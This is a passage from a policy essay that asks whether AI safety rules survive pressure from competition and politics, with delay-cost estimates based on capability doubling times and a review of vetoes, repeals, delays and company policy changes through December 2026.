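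If two developers improve at that rate and one loses two months, its horizon will be about 32% shorter than its rival's (2^(−2/3.6) ≈ 0.68). When the rival's model can manage tasks of 27 hours, the delayed developer's can manage tasks of about 18 hours. At the slower pace that O'Neill and colleagues took from earlier data, a doubling every seven months, the same delay would make its horizon only about 18% shorter.

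| Length of delay | Gap if horizons double every 3.6 months | Gap if they double every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 18% | 9% |
| 2 months | 32% | 18% |
| 6 months | 69% | 45% |

The doubling time is fairly robust. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%, which would put the two-month gap between about 30% and 35%. The horizons themselves were much less certain.

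A developer that tests every model for two months while its researchers carry on with the next one stays two months behind and never falls further. It is worse off if safety work slows the research. Stretching its doubling time from 3.6 months to 4 would leave it 21% behind after one year and 37% after two. A delay could also compound, because developers use their own models to build better ones. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, estimates that AI has already roughly doubled the speed of AI research. The compounding should matter less if the rule delays only the public release and the developer can still use the model internally, though that may not be safe. The example also assumes that the delayed firm learns nothing from its rival, but copying is usually easier than going first. Customers may also care less about this gap than about reliability, and prefer a model that rarely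 fails at one-hour tasks to one that succeeds half the time at 27-hour tasks.

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, law professor Abiri (2025) attacks the national version of the argument, calling it the "Regulation Sacrifice". Abiri says it depends on three assumptions: that a lead won by deregulating will last, that safety rules slow developers down a lot, and that being first makes a country safer.

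Against the first, he points out that on a public ranking in which users compare chatbots, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. If leads disappear within months, a country gives up lasting protection for a brief advantage. This is a good reply to a government, but a company may see it differently, because a few months in the lead can decide who signs the big contracts, and a two-month test is more likely to erase a narrow lead than a wide one.

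Abiri's evidence on the second assumption is mixed. China, the supposed beneficiary of American caution, has regulated generative AI since 2023, and its security assessment delayed Baidu's chatbot by about six months. Later Chinese models passed within weeks, once companies knew what paperwork to prepare. Abiri also cites American drug regulation, where the median review fell from 26.6 months to 9.9 after Congress introduced fees to fund reviewers and changed the procedures. Both cases show that governments can make reviews faster. But 9.9 months is almost three doublings at the current pace of AI, so a developer that waited that long alone would be about 85% behind. Drug companies accept the wait only because their competitors wait too.

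On the third assumption, Abiri argues that a country racing without safeguards gives its rivals the same dangerous capabilities once models leak or spread, and risks deploying systems it can't control. This is plausible, and it is the part of his case most relevant to whether governments should regulate, but it gives less reason to expect that they will. Abiri himself describes American officials and companies using the race to resist rules, and notes that China dropped a proposed licensing requirement before finalizing its own rules.

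A rule that bound every leading developer would remove the disadvantage, but each country would have to check that the others were complying. Koonin thinks such checks are close to hopeless, because software is easy to copy and a data center training an AI model looks much like one forecasting the weather. His claim that a bedroom can serve as the laboratory may be true of small models, but not of the largest. OpenAI has put the cost of a single five-gigawatt data center at $100 billion, and nobody can hide one. Inspectors would have more trouble working out what the computers inside were doing than finding the building.

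### Can safety become cheap?

The AI equivalent of Pielke's plan to make clean energy cheap would be to lower the safety cost until developers adopted safety measures for their own benefit. AE Studio, a company that does alignment research (work on making AI systems do what people intend), argues for this in *Alignment can be the ‘clean energy’ of AI* (2025). The company notes that solar panels fell from $100 per watt in the 1970s to under $0.30, and that places with little interest in the climate now buy them to save money.

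The essay's best example from AI is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and developers train the model to produce the kind the raters prefer. Researchers developed the method to make models less harmful, but it also made them far more useful, and nearly every major developer now uses it. The essay lists ten more techniques, several of which improve mathematical reasoning by having a model check its work. It proposes research grants and computing credits for developers who adopt such methods, with no penalty for those who don't.

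Steve Newman, a software entrepreneur, doubted in 2023 that the comparison would hold. In Second Thoughts' *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change*, he wrote that many clean technologies can now beat dirty ones on price, but that safe AI is unlikely to become economically superior to unsafe AI. He suggested limits on nuclear weapons as a better model. But he agreed with Pielke that better technology makes policy easier, since no government could have required electric cars given the batteries of the 1970s.

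Whether safety work helps a company sell its product depends on the kind of safety. Customers notice when a model ignores instructions or makes things up, so they will pay for the work that fixes it. They don't notice whether a developer has checked that its model won't help somebody make a bioweapon, or has protected it from theft, and a company that skips those precautions can sell an equally good product for less. Solar power had no such split, because a kilowatt-hour is the same whatever produced it and buyers choose the cheaper source. AE Studio concedes that its ten techniques are very unlikely to be enough for systems much smarter than people. One of the techniques reduces the loss of abilities during alignment training, so at least some of the alignment tax is real. A reader also objected that companies could collect safety subsidies by relabeling ordinary product research as safety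 work.

Newman was more hopeful about the total cost. Fighting climate change means spending trillions of dollars to rebuild much of the world's machinery, and he called the dollar cost of AI safety "trivial in comparison". In a footnote, he excluded the opportunities lost by not rushing ahead with unsafe systems. This is a large exclusion because the competition argument is about those lost opportunities. His comparison still suggests that safety research and inspectors would be easy to pay for, and that the political trouble will come from delay.

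In *Rules for Robots*, published by the free-market Competitive Enterprise Institute, James Broughel draws a warning from the Kyoto Protocol. He adapts a framework that the institute's founder, Fred Smith, applied to the treaty in 1997. Even after people agree that a risk is real and serious, they have to ask whether any policy can reduce it at a price they will accept. Broughel adds that the United States never joined Kyoto but roughly met the target it would have had. That is generous, since its emissions in 2012 were still about 5% above the 1990 level and the target was 7% below. The warning about price is sensible and very close to Pielke's. The American example is less reassuring for AI, because power companies switched from coal to shale gas to save money, and AI companies have no similar saving to gain from precautions that customers can't see.

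### Which rules should survive?

The analogue has two versions. In the voter-cost version, which is closer to Pielke's law, governments weaken or drop a rule when ordinary people notice what it costs them. In the industry-competition version, they do so when the rule puts developers at a disadvantage to rivals who don't have to follow it. Both versions predict that inexpensive rules will last, but their predictions differ for several other rules.

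| Rule | If voters' costs decide | If industry competition decides |
|---|---|---|
| Developers must publish a safety plan | Survives | Survives |
| One country makes developers wait months for approval | Survives, because few people notice | Gives way |
| All the leading countries require the same wait | Survives | Has a much better chance |
| A visible tax on every AI subscription | Gives way | May survive, since rivals pay it too |

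Neither version predicts moratoriums on data centers, since these bans are costly to the industry and popular with many voters. If they spread and last, public hostility to AI will have outweighed both growth and competition, at least locally.

The second row is the most useful test, but it needs a threshold set in advance. Otherwise a defender of the analogue could call the delay from any surviving rule small, as Pielke calls any surviving carbon price modest. Two months is a reasonable threshold because, at the current pace, a delay that long leaves a developer with a time horizon about a third shorter than its rival's. If a country requires a two-month wait, its main competitors don't, and the rule survives a serious attempt at repeal, that is strong evidence against the industry-competition version. If governments drop rules that would have delayed developers by only a few days, the size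 of the delay can't explain why, and the industry's political power becomes the more likely explanation.

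## What has happened to AI safety rules under pressure

By December 2026 there was a short record to compare with these predictions. One side calls simplification what the other calls a rollback, so the terms need defining. A veto or a lost vote blocks a rule before it starts, and a repeal removes one already in force. A delay changes the date but not the duties. Weakening a rule means cutting its duties or penalties, or giving companies a way to avoid them, and strengthening it means the reverse. A rule counts as kept only if it has survived an attempt to remove, postpone or override it, so a new law that nobody has attacked counts only as enacted.

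| Rule | What it asks of developers | Main argument against it | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 1047 | Test the costliest models and guard against catastrophe | Stifles innovation; badly aimed | Blocked, September 2024 |
| President Biden's AI order | Report safety tests of the largest models | Hinders American innovation | Repealed, January 2025 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | Manage risks and keep records | Burdens European firms; standards not ready | Delayed to 2027 and 2028 |
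| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Document models; assess the risks of the largest | Handicaps European developers | Kept |
| Anthropic's scaling policy | Pause if safeguards are not ready | Rivals would carry on | Weakened, February 2026 |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Hold back models without adequate safeguards | Rivals may release without them | Weakened, April 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety plan; report serious incidents | States should not each write their own rules | Kept |
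| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same as SB 53 | Vague and broad | Weakened; starts January 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | The same, plus yearly outside audits | States should not each write their own rules | Enacted; stricter than California's law |

### A veto in California and a repeal in Washington

The California legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024. It covered AI models that cost more than $100 million to train, and required their developers to test them, protect them from theft and be able to shut them down. The state could sue a developer whose model caused a disaster. *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill* (Brice, 2024) describes an intense industry lobbying campaign. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, while Anthropic and Elon Musk cautiously supported it, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024).

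Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) noted that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies and worried that the bill would curtail innovation. But his main complaint was about how the bill was drafted. Because it selected models by size, he said, it would hold large models to strict standards even for basic tasks and miss smaller models that were more dangerous.

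That objection can't have been decisive, because a year later Newsom signed SB 53, which also picks out companies by size, using the computing power used in training and whether annual revenue exceeds $500 million. The bigger change was that SB 53 places a lighter burden on developers. It mostly requires them to publish a safety plan, follow it and report serious incidents. An expert panel that Newsom convened after the veto had recommended more transparency, which may have helped, but large developers could also easily accept the new law.

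The industry's political influence is a more likely explanation for the veto of SB 1047 than competition with rivals. The bill set no waiting period, and it would have applied to any developer doing business in California, so a company that moved to Texas would still have had to comply if it wanted Californian customers. Developers were also very worried about lawsuits.

The repeal in Washington had even less to do with cost. President Biden's order of October 2023 required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the federal government, which probably slowed them very little. Donald Trump revoked it on his first day back in office. Kraus (2025), in *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*, reports that some Republicans suspect talk of AI safety is a cover for a left-wing social agenda. Party politics explains this repeal better than concern for economic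 growth does, as it did with the Inflation Reduction Act. The order was also easy to repeal, because a new president can revoke an executive order with a signature.

### Europe's delay

The EU's AI Act sets its strictest duties for "high-risk" uses, such as screening job applicants or deciding who gets credit. Those duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but amendments that came into force six days earlier postponed them, as Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports. They will now start in December 2027 for most high-risk systems and in August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. The European Parliament approved the change by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*.

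In a statement published by the EU's diplomatic service, EU governments presented the amendments as a step toward "a more competitive European Union" (EEAS, *Artificial Intelligence*). The expected savings were small. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a briefing for the Parliament (Niestadt, 2026), gives the European Commission's estimate that its proposal would save up to €429.5 million a year in administrative costs, or about one euro for each EU resident. More than half of that came from dropping a duty on companies to teach their staff about AI. The delay accounted for between €68 million and €204 million. These figures leave out any products that companies would have kept off the European market, so the true cost of the rules could be much higher.

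The rules were also delayed because the technical standards that would tell companies how to comply did not exist yet, and some countries were late in naming the authorities that would enforce the rules. If these were the only reasons, the rules could have started soon after the standards were ready, as the Commission had proposed, with the 2027 and 2028 dates as the latest start dates. The final law instead starts the rules on those dates regardless, which is what CCIA Europe, a technology trade group, had asked for. Fixed dates make planning easier, but they also mean that companies will wait until then even if the standards are ready sooner.

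The amendments left the Act's duties for general-purpose models on schedule, the National Law Review notes, although dozens of large European companies had asked in 2025 for a two-year pause that included them. Earlier, France had proposed extending the Act to these models, then turned against binding rules for them within 18 months, joined by Germany and Italy. In between, the French startup Mistral had raised €105 million. One of its co-founders, the former digital minister Cédric O, warned that high compliance costs "could kill Mistral". The argument was almost entirely about competition, and the EU still adopted a lighter version of the rules.

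Koonin expected governments to manage the uses of AI and fail to restrain the development of frontier models. The EU has so far done nearly the opposite, probably because the rules for high-risk uses burden thousands of European employers, banks and manufacturers, while the heaviest duties on general-purpose models apply to a few developers, most of them American, and consist largely of documents and risk assessments. The EU could still add rules when a harm was obvious. After a scandal involving Musk's chatbot Grok, the same amendments banned AI systems that make nude images of real people without their consent.

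### Promises that depend on rivals

Companies have been more open than governments about the effect of competition. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, promised to pause development if the company could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. The February 2026 rewrite removed that unconditional promise. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) explains that if one developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace".

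Anthropic's policy now separates what the company plans to do whatever its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic promises to delay its most capable models in two situations. If it has a clear lead, it will wait until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses the lead. If every competitor at that level has strong protections, it will wait until its own are at least as good. It says it would strongly consider pausing in a close race in which some rivals are careless, but it doesn't promise to, and this is where the competition argument is strongest.

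Anthropic (2026) gave reasons for the change besides competition. It said that its tests often could not settle whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, which made it hard to persuade anyone else to act. It also blamed an "anti-regulatory political climate" and pointed out that no company could meet the research institute RAND's highest security standard alone. It kept its existing safeguards against help with chemical and biological weapons, which it had found it could run at reasonable cost, but dropped the precaution whose cost had no upper limit.

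OpenAI made a milder change in April 2025. Its *Updating our Preparedness Framework* said that the company "may adjust our requirements" if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that it did not meaningfully raise the risk of severe harm. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still called the framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

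These two documents are the best evidence for the industry-competition version of the analogue, since both companies included provisions about their competitors in the rules. These rules are also the easiest to change, because no legislature has to agree.

Then, on November 30, 2026, Anthropic voluntarily delayed its next model. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that the delay would last at least six weeks, to improve security and alignment, and that the company might extend it in January. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that the delay applies to training, while Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reports that it applies to the release. Anthropic is also moving more than 100 people from building models to safety and security work. At the pace METR measured, losing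 six weeks would leave a developer's time horizon about 23% shorter than that of a rival who carried on. Six weeks is below the two-month threshold, but an extension could push the delay past it.

Anthropic's shares, which had begun trading that month, rose about 7% when the market opened. Investors apparently didn't think the delay would ruin the company. But one morning's price is weak evidence, and Nolan notes that rumors of an Anthropic breakthrough in defeating encryption had spread over the weekend.

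Amodei also wants a law that would make developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more powerful model to help build the next one. Anthropic will try a 14-day wait. If such a wait set back a developer's progress by its full length, 14 days would leave it about 8% behind a rival that didn't wait, and 60 to 90 days would leave it 32% to 43% behind. Much as the competition argument predicts, Anthropic is accepting the shorter wait alone but asking the government to impose the longer one on all developers.

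Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its lead for the sake of its mission. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that the company sometimes does the right thing when doing so hurts it in the near term and sometimes doesn't, and that even its best practices are "woefully inadequate".

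### The state laws

In 2025 Republicans in Congress tried to impose a ten-year moratorium on state regulation of AI. Supporters argued that fifty sets of rules would slow American companies in the race with China. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strike the moratorium from a budget bill. The margin overstates support for state regulation, since even Ted Cruz, the moratorium's main champion, voted to strike it after a compromise collapsed. Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee had withdrawn from that compromise because she feared it would weaken protections for children and for musicians whose voices AI can copy. Many Republican governors also disliked the moratorium because it took power from their states. The moratorium failed, despite the argument about competition with China, mainly because of concerns about states' authority and about harms other than catastrophe.

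The White House tried again in December with an executive order aimed at curbing state AI laws. Governor Kathy Hochul still signed New York's RAISE Act that month, and California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026) warned that the Justice Department might challenge the RAISE Act.

Hochul signed the bill on condition that the legislature amend it. The version passed in June 2025 allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, and the final law cut these to $1 million and $3 million. She objected that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments brought the text close to California's, so companies don't have to follow two different systems.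 Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) says they also added some duties, such as disclosing who owns a developer. Better drafting can explain much of this, but not the 90% cut in maximum fines.

Illinois went further in July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that the state's law, SB 315, is the first in any state to make large developers hire an independent auditor every year. The audits start in January 2028. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* gives the maximum fine as $3 million for repeat violations. That is 0.6% of a year's revenue for a company with revenue of $500 million, and a smaller share for the leading developers, which are much larger. *America's Toughest AI Safety Law Just Passed in Illinois* (da Costa) reports that OpenAI, which had opposed SB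 1047, backed this bill, while industry trade groups opposed it.

*Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) explains that the auditors will check whether companies follow their own safety plans. These checks make broken promises riskier, but they also give cautious lawyers a reason to promise less.

Both versions of the analogue predict that cheap rules will survive, so the survival of these laws is weak evidence against either. But over nine months, despite a hostile White House and an accelerating technology race, the states moved from requiring safety plans to requiring outside audits. That is stronger evidence against the idea that competition steadily weakens rules. According to Dougherty (2026), lawmakers estimate that California, New York and Illinois make up about 40% of the American AI market, so developers cannot easily avoid these laws by leaving those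 states.

### Votes against data centers

On November 3, 2026, Americans voted on local measures to restrict data centers. CNBC counted 41 such measures in ten states, and voters sided against data centers on nearly all of them, as Political Wire reported in *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota.

The voters who rejected data centers turned down investment, contrary to what a general law that growth wins would predict. They were not voting for AI safety, though. Opponents cited utility bills, water use and air pollution, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026). Pielke expects resistance to higher household bills to defeat climate policy, but here it worked against the AI industry. A town near a data center bears much of the nuisance and gets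 only a small part of the benefit. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei describes the hostility as also an outlet for wider fears about AI's effect on jobs. Local opposition may not slow AI much, since a company that loses in one town can often build in another.

### Rules still undecided

In the same essay, from June 2026, Amodei called for binding federal rules modeled on the regulation of aircraft. Outside experts would test the most powerful models for risks involving cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, and the government could block or reverse a release. Amodei argued that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that was very good at finding security flaws, showed beyond doubt that the dangers were real. Such a law would bind both Anthropic and its competitors, but a company that already spends heavily on testing would lose less than most.

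The White House has moved in this direction without legislation, through a voluntary accord that Trump and leading AI companies signed on September 29, 2026. On December 3 the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, according to Reuters in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). The minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the auditors may be hired before the standards are set. Because the main American developers signed together, none of them loses ground to the others by complying. The consequences for a company that ignores the accord are much less clear.

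Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares three proposals in Congress, none of which had become law by December 4. All three would let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model is released. The SAFE AI Act, a draft with one Republican backer, would let the government limit how fast capabilities grow, but most of its measures would take 18 months to start. At the current pace, time horizons would double five times in those 18 months, a 32-fold increase.

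Companies that try to slow down together without a law also risk antitrust suits, because antitrust law exists partly to stop rivals from agreeing to hold back their products. On September 18 a group of chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing AI amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Anthropic's Dario Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while OpenAI's Sam Altman said that safety work need not wait for one. If the subscribers win, developers who want a joint slowdown will probably need the government to order it.

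### How much the record can prove

None of the laws in the table makes developers wait months for approval, though such a rule would best distinguish between the two versions of the analogue. China's early reviews came closest, but they soon shrank from months to weeks. Most of the rules that survived cost little to comply with, but we can't tell how costly ones would have fared because hardly anyone proposed them. Amodei says that transparency laws "felt like all that was possible" in earlier years, and also that nobody then knew enough about the risks to aim stricter rules well. If advocates held back because they expected to lose, growth and competition had more influence than the list of vetoes and repeals suggests, but we can't infer that if advocates simply didn't yet know what to require.

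The three state laws are also closer to one success than to three, because New York copied much of its law from California's and Illinois borrowed from both. How strong the analogue looks depends on the cutoff date. It looked strong in February 2026, when Biden's order was gone, the EU was preparing its delay and Anthropic was withdrawing its promise to pause. It looked weaker by December, when the White House had its accord, Illinois had its audits and Congress had three serious proposals. A dangerous new model had come out in between, which suggests that visible or imminent harm can move policy faster than competition holds it back.

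The AI laws are also very young. SB 53 has been in force for eleven months, New York's and Illinois's laws start in January 2027, and no auditor will examine a developer under the Illinois law before 2028. By comparison, Australia's carbon price lasted two years before Parliament repealed it, and Canada's consumer carbon charge lasted six.
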